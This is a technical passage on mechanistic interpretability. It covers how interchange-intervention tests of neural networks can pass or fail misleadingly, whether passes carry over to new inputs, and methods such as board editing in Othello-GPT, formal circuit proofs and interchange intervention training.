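The first term penalizes distance from the average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The tester multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual loss. On a Llama-based language model, small values of this weight reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

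The detailed figures come from synthetic data. Grant and colleagues generated states in ten classes, with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, and trained a small network to classify them. They then learned alignments with either the usual loss or a version of the new loss that applies only to the dimensions aligned with each variable.

| Training loss | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
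|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The distance fell by more than three quarters, while IIA was already so high that it had almost no room to improve. The new loss also did better when alignments were tested on classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, regressing IIA for these classes on divergence in training gave a coefficient of −0.34 and an R² of 0.73. By that fit, IIA is about 3.4 percentage points lower for each extra 0.1 of distance, so the gap in distance in the table would correspond to less than one point of IIA.

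The regression doesn't show that divergence causes the loss of accuracy, because the 30 runs used three training objectives, and an objective could affect divergence and accuracy separately. Grant and colleagues also caution that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

Using averages as targets can also pull patched states towards the wrong answer. The ReLU network assigns the average of its two class-A states to class B, so the loss would have this effect if "class A" were the only high-level variable. The method is safer if all natural states with the same high-level values lie close together.

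It also needs natural examples of the combination that the swap is meant to create, because it averages over them. In the language model experiment, the dataset contained few such examples, so Grant and colleagues generated an extra input for each swap.

### What a ban on unnatural states would cost

A tester could go further and discard every swap that produces an unnatural state. This would remove the false passes and false failures described above, but it would also make swaps much less informative.

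In the six-input addition example, five swaps of P have a predicted output of 1, and all five combine numbers that never occur together in the test set, such as 2 and 2. Banning such combinations would discard exactly these five swaps, and the network that always outputs 0 would then score 100% instead of 86%.

The loss is built into the method. If the later layers depend only on the swapped layer, replacing its entire state with one from an ordinary run makes them repeat what they did in that run, as in the hand-built equality network. They receive a new input only when the swap creates a new combination of activations, which is also when a hidden pathway can become active.

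It therefore seems better to keep these swaps and score them separately. A tester can record how far each patched state lies from the natural ones, which units fire that never fire on ordinary inputs, and whether patching a learned direction has more effect than patching the whole state. Each check misses some cases. For example, looking for newly active units would catch unit 3 in the ReLU network but not the cancelling neurons, which are active on every input. If the high-level model fails only on unnatural states, it may be wrong about those interventions but still accurate for ordinary runs.

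## Checking whether a pass carries over to other inputs

An interchange test covers only some of the inputs a network will receive. Even if every swap on the test set passes and no patched state is unnatural, the high-level model can still be wrong about which part of the input matters, and the mistake may show up only on other inputs.

### Two inputs that are always equal

The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a network that takes two numbers, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3. X2 has no effect on the output. The test set contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are equal in every test.

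The high-level model is a chain, Y1 → Y2 → Y3, in which each variable copies the one before. The tester correctly aligns Y2 with X3 and Y3 with the output, but aligns Y1 with X2 instead of X1.

| Input | Intervention on the middle variable | Network: X2, X3, X5 | High-level model: Y1, Y2, Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | Set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
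| (1, 1) | Set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), not in the test set | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Only the last row shows the mistake. The first four rows agree, so the alignment gets an IIA of 100%. Comparing intermediate values doesn't expose the mistake, because they agree too. Restricting the map doesn't expose it either, because each high-level variable here just takes the value of its counterpart.

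If the two numbers really are always equal, the high-level model always gives the right values, so one could object that it is fine. The post argues that the goal is to learn how the network computes its answer and to use that knowledge on new inputs. Someone who discovers that a network adds its two inputs can predict its output for any new pair, including (1, 0), which someone who believes that X2 drives the output will get wrong.

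The post covers only interventions on intermediate variables. Copying X2 alone from (1, 1) into (0, 0) would expose the mistake, because the high-level model predicts an output of 1 and the network still outputs 0. But that swap amounts to running the input (0, 1), which isn't in the test set. The post also notes that readers can treat the two numbers as a single variable, which makes the swap impossible. In practice, a tester can often write the missing input and should add it to the test set.

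### What a variable responds to and what it affects

A swap overwrites a variable, which disconnects it from its causes. The swap therefore directly tests the variable's downstream effects, but it tests its response to upstream causes only through the choice of source inputs.

Suppose that some neurons hold f(x) on input x, while the high-level model assigns them the value f′(x). Suppose also that both models compute their output from this value and the base input using the same function g. For a swap from source s into base b, the network outputs g(f(s), b) and the high-level model predicts g(f′(s), b). These can differ only if f(s) and f′(s) differ. If f and f′ agree on every input in the test set, no swap from those inputs can distinguish them, however many bases the tester tries.

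With n inputs there are n² swaps of a single variable, but only n source runs on which to compare f with f′.

In the puzzle, X3 is 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on (1, 1). Four functions of the two numbers fit these values: "the first is 1", "the second is 1", "both are 1" and "at least one is 1". Adding the input (1, 0), where X3 is 1, rules out "the second is 1" and "both are 1". The tester also needs (0, 1) to distinguish "the first is 1" from "at least one is 1".

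Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state which hypotheses their evidence cannot separate. In causal inference, such a set of hypotheses is called an equivalence class. In one of their examples, a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts can recover sentiment if sentiment changes independently of other concepts across the pairs, but if sentiment and topic always change together, it recovers neither separately. They also note that a successful intervention on a model's refusals supports a claim about the tested conditions, but not about new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around those refusals).

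Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they studied the retina with simple bars and grids. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so those experiments could never have revealed what these neurons do, as Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) note in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

### Whether an explanation should state its conditions

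A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that new inputs can break any explanation. If an explanation passes on n inputs, numbered 1 to n, we can build a second network that receives the number as an extra input. This network ignores the number if it is at most n, and otherwise adds 1 to all its values. The explanation passes for the second network on the n original inputs, but fails on the first input when its number is changed to n + 1.

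The post's author agrees and thinks researchers should work out which assumptions would exclude networks like this one. In the commenter's construction, the explanation correctly describes how the network handles the n inputs but leaves out a mechanism that none of them triggers. The puzzle is different because X2 never affects the output, so the explanation is already wrong about (0, 0) and (1, 1).

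Another comment suggests that explanations should state the conditions under which they hold. Networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, and explaining the typical case is still useful. The high-level model in the puzzle would then apply only when X1 equals X2. The author accepts that this condition would make the model's predictions correct, but not that it would make the model a good account of the mechanism.

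Both seem right. A user who reads the condition knows not to trust the model on (1, 0), which is useful even if the account of the mechanism is wrong. But a tester has to notice the correlation before writing it down. This is easy with two numbers and harder in ordinary text, where many features vary together.

### Grouping inputs that pass together

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for such conditions in the swap results themselves. They first trained GPT-2 Small on a logic task with six symbols. The right answer is "(o1 and o2) or o3", where o1 and o2 are each true when a particular pair of symbols differs, and o3 is true when another pair matches. The network got 99.7% of test inputs right.

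Li and colleagues deliberately started with a high-level model that contains only the final answer. Distributed alignment search found a site in layer 7 where copying "the answer" from a source gave the predicted output about 78% of the time. That is clearly better than chance but too low for the site to hold the answer on every input. To find out where the description fails, they use four steps:

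1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary errors don't count against the explanation.
2. Find a candidate alignment by any standard method.
3. Swap between pairs of inputs in both directions. Connect two inputs if every swap between them succeeds, and search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

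Finding the largest fully connected group is too slow on big graphs, so the third step uses a shortcut. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs, keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely connected, and returns the largest group it finds.

In the logic task, this group consisted mostly of inputs on which o1 and o2 are not both true. On those inputs the answer is o3, so a site that holds only o3 looks like one that holds the answer. This is the same problem as in the LessWrong puzzle, but in a trained network. The wrong label would score nearly perfectly on a test set of these inputs.

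We can check this reading against the 78%. Let o4 stand for "o1 and o2". If the site holds exactly o3, then after a swap the network combines the source's o3 with the base's o4.

| o4 in the base | o4 in the source | Share of pairs | High-level prediction | Network's output | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 9/16 | Source's o3 | Source's o3 | Always |
| True | True | 1/16 | True | True | Always |
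| False | True | 3/16 | True | Source's o3 | Half the time |
| True | False | 3/16 | Source's o3 | True | Half the time |

If the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time, the total is 13/16, or 81%, which is close to the measured figure.

Li and colleagues report high scores within both groups and low scores between them. The second group's high score means little, because the answer is always True when o1 and o2 are both true, so any swap within that group passes even if the site does nothing. The boundary between the groups is more useful because it shows that the high-level model needs a separate variable for o4.

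They then added o4, found a site that partly matched it, and repeated the procedure. This time the boundary depended on o1, so they split o4 into o1 and o2. Starting from the answer alone, they recovered the structure "(o1 and o2) or o3" and ruled out "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)", which gives the same answers.

#### Two tests on pretrained models

The second task asks the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to find an item in a list. The prompt contains ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question like "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis is that the model finds the answer using a variable that records the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of pairs were connected. The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the remaining questions were mostly about the six in between. Earlier work had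 found the same pattern by inspecting each position by hand.

On new inputs, the rule "one of the first three or the last" picked out a group with an IIA of 90%, in which 81% of pairs were connected. The share of connected pairs is lower because a pair counts as connected only if the swap succeeds in both directions, and 0.9² is 0.81. A classifier that used the model's internal features did better, with an IIA of 98% and 97% of pairs connected. This result is informative because most swaps among four different positions should change the answer.

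The third result is much weaker. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city, separately from the city's country, continent and time zone. The alignment scored only 14.3% on held-out swaps. Grouping produced one set of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a large remainder with a very low score. But copying the language from one English-speaking city to another should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect on the output would also pass those swaps. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general.

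The procedure selects inputs whose swaps pass, so it can favor inputs whose swaps are easy to pass. Each group therefore also needs a separate score for swaps that should change the output.

### Using different high-level models for different inputs

A network may also use one method on some inputs and another on the rest. No single high-level model would then get a perfect score, and an average of, say, 70% would not show why. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) divide the inputs into cells and give each cell its own high-level model. On any input, only the variables of its cell's model have values.

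The main example is GPT-2 Small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. The candidate models store one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. In layers 1 to 4, the models that store a single number did well, so the network had not yet added anything. Between layers 4 and 11, every model except the one that stores the total was partly right. The model that stores the sum of the first two numbers did better than those that store other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't use the third number while it processes the second. By layer 11, only the model that stores the total did well.

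The model that stores the total passes in every layer, but its passing shows only that the network produces the answer, not how. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. They measure the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs that it assigns to models other than the trivial one. A tester can always raise IIA by moving difficult inputs to the trivial model, so IIA and strength should be reported together.

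To choose the cells, the algorithm builds a graph for each candidate model. The line between two inputs has weight 1 if swaps succeed in both directions, 0.5 if they succeed in only one and 0 if they succeed in neither. For each model, the algorithm adds inputs, starting with the best connected, while the average weight stays above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest resulting set to its model, removes those inputs and repeats the process with the rest.

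In layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%. At 80% there was no difference. Pîslar and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Small on logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. A network can work out the expression in parentheses and then negate it, or first rewrite the whole expression as "X or not Y". In layer 10, single models reached an IIA of 100% on at most half of the inputs. One combination covered 75% and another 88%.

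Some of this improvement comes from testing fewer swaps. The graphs score only pairs within the same cell, because a variable that is empty on the source has no value to copy into the base. Splitting 1,000 inputs into two equal cells leaves 500,000 of the million swaps to test. The algorithm also returns a list of inputs rather than a rule. A list is enough when a tester can try all 64 or all 1,000 inputs, but an explanation of a language model needs a rule that covers untried texts, like the rules Li and colleagues obtain from their classifiers.

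### Simplified models that failed on new inputs

Friedman and colleagues tested transfer directly, though without swaps. They replaced part of a network with a simplified version that was easier to interpret, then checked whether the original and simplified versions still gave the same answers on new kinds of input.

Friedman and colleagues first studied two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 sequences of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. The second layer finds the right opening bracket by comparing vectors. The researchers took these vectors from 1,000 training sequences, found the directions in which the vectors vary most, and discarded the other directions.

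With only four directions left, the simplified network gave nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. The four directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, that are enough only for familiar patterns.

A simplification can also make a network seem to generalize better than it does. Another simplification made the second layer attend only to the bracket with the highest score. It matched the original network well except on sequences nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

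Friedman and colleagues found a smaller effect in networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified versions matched the originals less often on the new languages, most clearly when the task was to copy a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in a new language. More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because other clues in real code show which bracket comes next.

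One possible cause is that networks don't represent everything they use equally strongly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. With only the two strongest directions, accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only with four or more directions.

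Distributed alignment search chooses directions by their effect on the output. But it fits them to a particular set of inputs, so it could miss a direction that matters only on other inputs.

### Using swaps to predict errors on new inputs

More encouraging evidence comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They asked whether a mechanism found on familiar inputs can reveal when a model will get an unfamiliar one wrong. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

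1. Find the activations for a high-level variable, using inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on a new input and copy those activations into runs on several of the familiar inputs.
3. Check how often the output changes as the high-level model predicts. If it usually does, predict that the model's answer to the new input is right.

The method can be used without knowing the right answer. In the simplest case, it checks whether the copied activations reproduce the model's own answer in other contexts.

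Huang and colleagues tried this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five tasks and two kinds of unfamiliar input for each. They scored every method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 matches guessing and 1 is a perfect score. The alternatives included the model's own confidence and a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt.

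| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence, best version | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Who received the object? Names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Facts about cities and other entities, in another language | 90%, 86% | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
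| Exam questions with a distracting addition | 65%, 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten settings and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was largest on tasks with a well-understood mechanism. For the exam questions, which cover many subjects, the high-level model specifies little more than that the network picks an option, and using confidence worked nearly as well. On familiar inputs, the probe often did as well or better, so testing only on those inputs would not have shown which method transfers.

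A second method, value probing, avoids the extra runs. It trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the aligned activations and treats a clear reading as a sign that the answer is right. It worked less well, scoring 0.611 on the task with foreign names.

The results support the claim that the variable's location carries over to other inputs, and that it remains useful even when the model begins to make mistakes. They don't establish that a pass carries over, because counterfactual simulation runs new swaps for every new input to check whether the mechanism still works there.

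IIA was also an imperfect guide to which location to use. Locations with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relation disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some locations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors on new inputs poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether or not it answers correctly. A tester with several high-scoring locations can choose between them by comparing how well each predicts errors.

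### Circuits found on different inputs

Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can do the task without the rest of the network. If they find different circuits on different inputs, they may conclude that the network uses different mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

The task was to continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", the model should produce D. The vocabulary was divided into four bands, from rare to common, and a fifth condition, the control, sampled words by their frequency. An automatic search ran three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

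Makou and colleagues found different circuits for different word-frequency bands, and those for rare words were larger. Much of this variation came from the search, which returned different circuits when they repeated it on the same band. Connections found for only one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also worked.

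Finding no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer, and confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule. The same tests detected the difference in all six. On the Pythia models, the tests could reliably detect an advantage for a circuit's own band only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They could also have missed differences between positions in the text.

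When running a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections that the search rejected. In these experiments, that raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, which is what Makou and colleagues recommend. They also recommend testing each circuit on every condition before claiming that two mechanisms differ.

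*Certified Circuits* (2026), by contrast, treats overlap as evidence. It uses a search that leaves out unstable components to find circuits for image categories in the standard dataset ImageNet, then repeats the search on altered or unusual images of the same categories. The two circuits generally overlapped more than those from an ordinary search, except on ImageNet-O, a set of anomalous images, where overlap varied widely between categories. Given the results on Pythia, low overlap alone doesn't show that the network processes those images differently. Running each circuit on the other's images would be a better test.

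A circuit's score on one dataset can also poorly predict its behaviour on another, depending on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size, made by editing known ones. On a task where the model must produce a number greater than a given one, the scores ranked two edited circuits in the wrong order 4.4% of the time when the replacement values came from other inputs, as in a swap. When the replacement values were zero, the error rate was 53.4%, no better than chance.

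Replacing activations with zero can work better than replacing them with their average. When the researchers compared known circuits with edited ones on the task of identifying who received an object, using the average gave the wrong order 33.9% of the time, against 3.9% for zero. A tester choosing between two explanations should therefore compare them on held-out inputs as well, and with more than one kind of replacement.

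## Testing interventions that no input produces

A swap can only copy activations that some run of the network has produced. Nesting swaps makes more interventions reachable, but to go further, a tester has to find new inputs, write activations that no run supplied, prove something about every activation state in a region, or train the network until the high-level model holds.

### Writing new inputs

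Adding a new input is the easiest way to extend the test. The network computes the missing state from that input, so the tester doesn't have to guess which activations represent the new value. The tester only needs to write the input and work out the high-level model's values on it.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses multiple-choice prompts that label four options with capital letters, and its high-level variable is the position of the right option. It finds a subspace for this variable in the language model Gemma-2-2B, freezes it and then changes the labels. With lowercase letters in both base and source, every swap gave the predicted answer. With digits in the source and capitals in the base, 92% to 96% did. With digits in the base, the figure depended on the source's labels and fell as low as 45% to 49%, compared with 32% for no edit. The model answers 95% of digit-labelled questions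 correctly, so on those prompts it must get the position partly from outside the subspace, which tests using only letters could not have shown.

New inputs can also produce the same high-level value in different ways. In the board game Othello, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a network trained to continue championship games. The network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the experimenters replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. A network trained on random legal games did much better.

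But a network can answer new inputs correctly and still do poorly on interchange tests. Geiger and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and added training examples made by exchanging phrases between existing ones. BERT then answered perfectly, but its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed very low. New inputs extend an interchange test only if the tester also uses them as bases and sources.

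### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Sometimes no permitted input produces the value the tester wants. The best-known experiment of this kind also uses Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, without the board or the rules, but the network's top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

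The natural high-level model has a variable for each square (black, white or empty), which depends on the moves so far, and an output that lists the legal next moves. The rules give an answer for any arrangement of discs, including those that no legal game reaches. To test these, Li and colleagues wrote boards into the activations:

1. They trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to read every square from the activations at the latest move. In the seventh layer it misread 1.7% of squares, against 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.
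2. They took an unfinished game and chose one square to change, for example from white to black.
3. They adjusted the activations x by gradient descent until the probe read the changed board B′:

$$x' = x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

where p is the probe, L is its error relative to B′ and α is the step size.

4. They ran the next layer, made the same edit there, and continued to the last layer. Starting at the fourth layer worked best.

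The edit must be repeated because later layers also draw on earlier moves, whose activations still reflect the original game. In one example, the network restored the old disc one layer after the first edit and stopped doing so only after further edits. A hard intervention requires holding the edited disc in place like this. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) concludes more generally that one layer may be enough to read a world model but not to control it.

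Li and colleagues tested 1,000 "natural" cases, in which legal play can reach the edited board, and 1,000 "unnatural" cases, in which it can't. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The baseline is the number of errors when the network runs without an edit.

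| Test | Baseline errors per case | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, natural boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unnatural boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Under this count, each illegal move among the top N adds two errors, because it also takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.06 errors per case therefore means at most 3% of the unnatural cases contained any mistake.

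This is strong evidence because the probe was trained only to read boards, with no information about how edits changed the moves. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, trains directly for the predicted output. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a non-linear probe might compute the board itself. The evidence partly answers this concern, because if only the probe computed the board, there would be little reason to expect the network's later layers to respond to an edit with the right moves.

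Each unnatural board, however, differs by only one square from the board of a real game, and that square's new state is usually one it has in other games, so only the combination is new. The experiment therefore shows that the network applies the rules to combinations it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't test setting a variable to a value that no input gives it, such as S = 4 in the addition example.

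#### Later experiments

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a much simpler edit for the same network. A linear probe for black and white has at most 75% accuracy, but one for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, has up to 99.6%. Adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer is enough to change a square. On 1,000 cases, flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per case, against a baseline of 2.72. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors per case, against a baseline of 2.73, even though an occupied square never becomes empty in a real game.

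*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes these results by saying that the network updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often has the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may also use shortcuts, such as treating most empty squares as legal. Board edits still worked in the endgame, with 0.11 errors per case. A successful edit therefore shows that the network uses the board, but doesn't rule out that it also uses something else.

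Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained new networks of the same size on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Editing the variants' boards with directions learned from ordinary Othello worked nearly as well as using directions learned from the variants themselves. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) applies the same kind of edit to chess. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovered the Othello board from seven language models, which shows that the board can be read but not that it can be edited.

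### Specifying an edit by its answer

An Othello edit needs a probe trained on labels for the variable. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* instead lets the tester specify the answer an edit should produce. The tester writes a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a rule for choosing among them. For a multiple-choice question, the list is the four labels in order, and the rule for a swap is to choose the base's label at the source's position.

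The rest comes from the model, whose probabilities for the listed answers, scaled to add up to 1, form its "reading". If it gives 0.70 to the second label and 0.05 to each of the others, the reading is about (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). Training searches for a small subspace in which a swap moves the base's reading to the one the rule prescribes. The training targets can be built without the correct answers, even for questions the model gets wrong.

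To make an edit without a source, the method also learns a matrix G that turns the difference between the requested reading q* and the current reading q into a change ζ inside the subspace:

$$\zeta = G\,[\,\mathrm{lo}(q^*)-\mathrm{lo}(q)\,]$$

Here lo(q) lists the log-odds of each answer relative to the last answer. A cap limits the size of ζ. Half of the training requests are readings that other prompts produce, and the other half are random.

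The experimenters compared this with the same kind of controller in other subspaces of equal size, using requests for a single clear answer:

| Subspace in which the controller acts | Multiple-choice requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| Trained together with the controller | 94.8% |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 83.9% |
| Found by distributed alignment search | 81.7% |
| Random | 34.2% |

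The directions in the second row have no particular connection to the position of the right option, yet a trained controller gets 84% of requests right with them. Because training rewards the answer, this success mainly shows that the tester can steer the output from those directions. The paper therefore treats the controller as a steering method for use inside a subspace that has already passed a swap test. The cap on the edit's size is also loose, because it is based on distances between whole activation vectors. The edit uses only 16 directions, so it could move the activation further along them than a swap normally does.

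The method did worse on arithmetic, where the variable is the carry in a sum such as 47 + 28 and the two listed answers are 75 and 65. It succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 51% for a swap from a real prompt and 50% for chance. Success rises to 93% if only the two listed answers count, so the edit usually makes the right answer the more likely of the two, but the model often writes a third number. A version trained to keep probability on the listed answers reached 75% in free text.

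These requests are all for realised values, since other prompts have the right option in every position and sums with and without a carry are both common. Requests for mixed readings, such as an even split between two labels, go beyond them. The total variation distance from the requested reading, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to reach it, was 0.10 after the edit, 0.18 after a swap from the prompt with the nearest reading, and 0.44 with no edit. But the high-level variable has no value "half second, half third", so the edit produces a new mixture of outputs without testing a new high-level intervention.

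### Proving a claim for every state in a region

A tester who tries a thousand activation states knows nothing for certain about the states between them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, close this gap for circuits, using software that proves properties of neural networks. The claim is that a circuit C gives nearly the same output as the full network N whatever the components outside it do, within limits. Let Z be a continuous region of inputs, such as all images whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a real image, and let A(Z) be the set of states that the outside components take on inputs in Z. The verifier has to prove that

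$$\lvert C(x\mid \text{outside}=a)-N(x)\rvert\le\delta\quad\text{for every } a\in A(Z)$$

for each reference input x, where δ is the permitted difference. To do this, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network. The network runs on an arbitrary input from Z and supplies the outside activations, and the verifier bounds the difference between the outputs. A greedy search removes components one at a time for as long as the proof succeeds.

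Circuits that the same search found by setting the outside activations to zero, without a proof, often failed this stricter test:

| Task | Components in the network | Zero-setting circuits that pass | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway images | 8 filters | 57% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 58% | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 38% | 48 minutes |
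| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46% | 90 minutes |

The proved circuits were about as small as the others, but these networks are tiny. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, compared with billions in a language model. Current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

A larger region also makes the result less useful. In a related test, the circuit had to match the network on every image in the region while the components outside the circuit stayed at zero. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.005, the proved circuits averaged 14.5 neurons. At 0.05 they averaged 28.8 of the 31 neurons, which is almost the whole network, so proving that they match the network shows little.

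These proofs cover infinitely many states, including those between samples, but some input in Z produces each state that the outside components take. In principle, a proof can also cover states that no input produces, and for the hand-built equality network it takes only a few lines. With ε = 0.1, the network outputs False exactly when one of the sums p and q is more than 19 times the other. Suppose the second pair contains only triangles and squares, so q is 0 or 1.617. If p lies anywhere from 0.085 to 30.7, the network outputs False when q is 0 and True when q is 1.617, as it should when the first pair is unequal. Every value of p in this range can therefore count as Y1 = False, although inputs produce only a few of them. At p = 0, Y1 is True. All other values of p, like the 0.01 discussed earlier, fit neither value of Y1.

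This kind of proof shows how far the map from activations to high-level values extends and where it has to stop. Hadad and colleagues don't attempt such a proof for trained networks.

### Training the structure in

Unlike the methods so far, interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the network's weights until the results of its swaps match those of a chosen high-level model. For each pair of inputs, it performs the swap in both models and adjusts the network's weights toward the high-level model's answer. The adjustment reaches the weights through both the base run and the source run. One such update raised the IIA of the small "both are true" network from 81.25% to 100%.

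If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, every swap agrees. It is harder to tell whether the structure also holds for values that training left out, but an experiment on images gives a clear answer. Each input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. A digit from 0 to 3 selects the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training set never has a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 in the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 in the bottom right. The high-level model has a variable for each digit, so three of its four variables have values that no training input produces.

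| Training | Correct answers, training and new images | IIA, training and new images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1%, 0.0% | 88.8%, 20.6% |
| With swaps inside the same quadrant | 99.4%, 0.1% | 99.5%, 16.9% |
| With swaps between quadrants as well | 99.6%, 93.9% | 99.0%, 94.9% |
| With new images made by exchanging quadrants | 99.4%, 90.9% | 98.9%, 92.0% |

The second row shows that a pass can mean little outside the test set. The network passed 99.5% of swaps on the training images but failed more than 80% of swaps on images with the missing values.

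Swaps between quadrants fix the problem because they supply values that the training images lack. For example, the bottom-left quadrant does contain 2s, so copying its activations into the top right sets the top-right variable to 2. Training therefore covered the missing values directly instead of extrapolating to them. New images made by exchanging quadrants supply the same values and work nearly as well, probably because each quadrant's activations sit in an early layer, directly above its part of the image.

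On a second task, a network had to guide an agent to an object in a grid. An added objective trained it to encode the high-level values explicitly. It gave exactly the right sequence of actions for 80% of commands with new colour combinations and 75% with new size combinations, but still only 15% with new directions and 26% with new lengths. Its IIA was 12% for new directions and 8% for new lengths. Training on swaps improved all four results over ordinary training, but a tester who needs the high-level model to hold for a particular value should make sure the training covers that value.

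### Whether an unrealised state can refute a high-level model

If a tester writes a state into the network that no input produces, and the output contradicts the high-level model, one could object that this doesn't refute the model. The network never enters that state on its own, so there may be no fact about what the state represents beyond the meaning the tester chose. The written state may also have activated a hidden pathway.

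The objection is right about many failures. In the equality network, a value of p above 30.7 behaves like neither an equal pair nor an unequal one. This failure shows only that the map can't extend to those values, and it would be odd to conclude from it that the network doesn't compare pairs.

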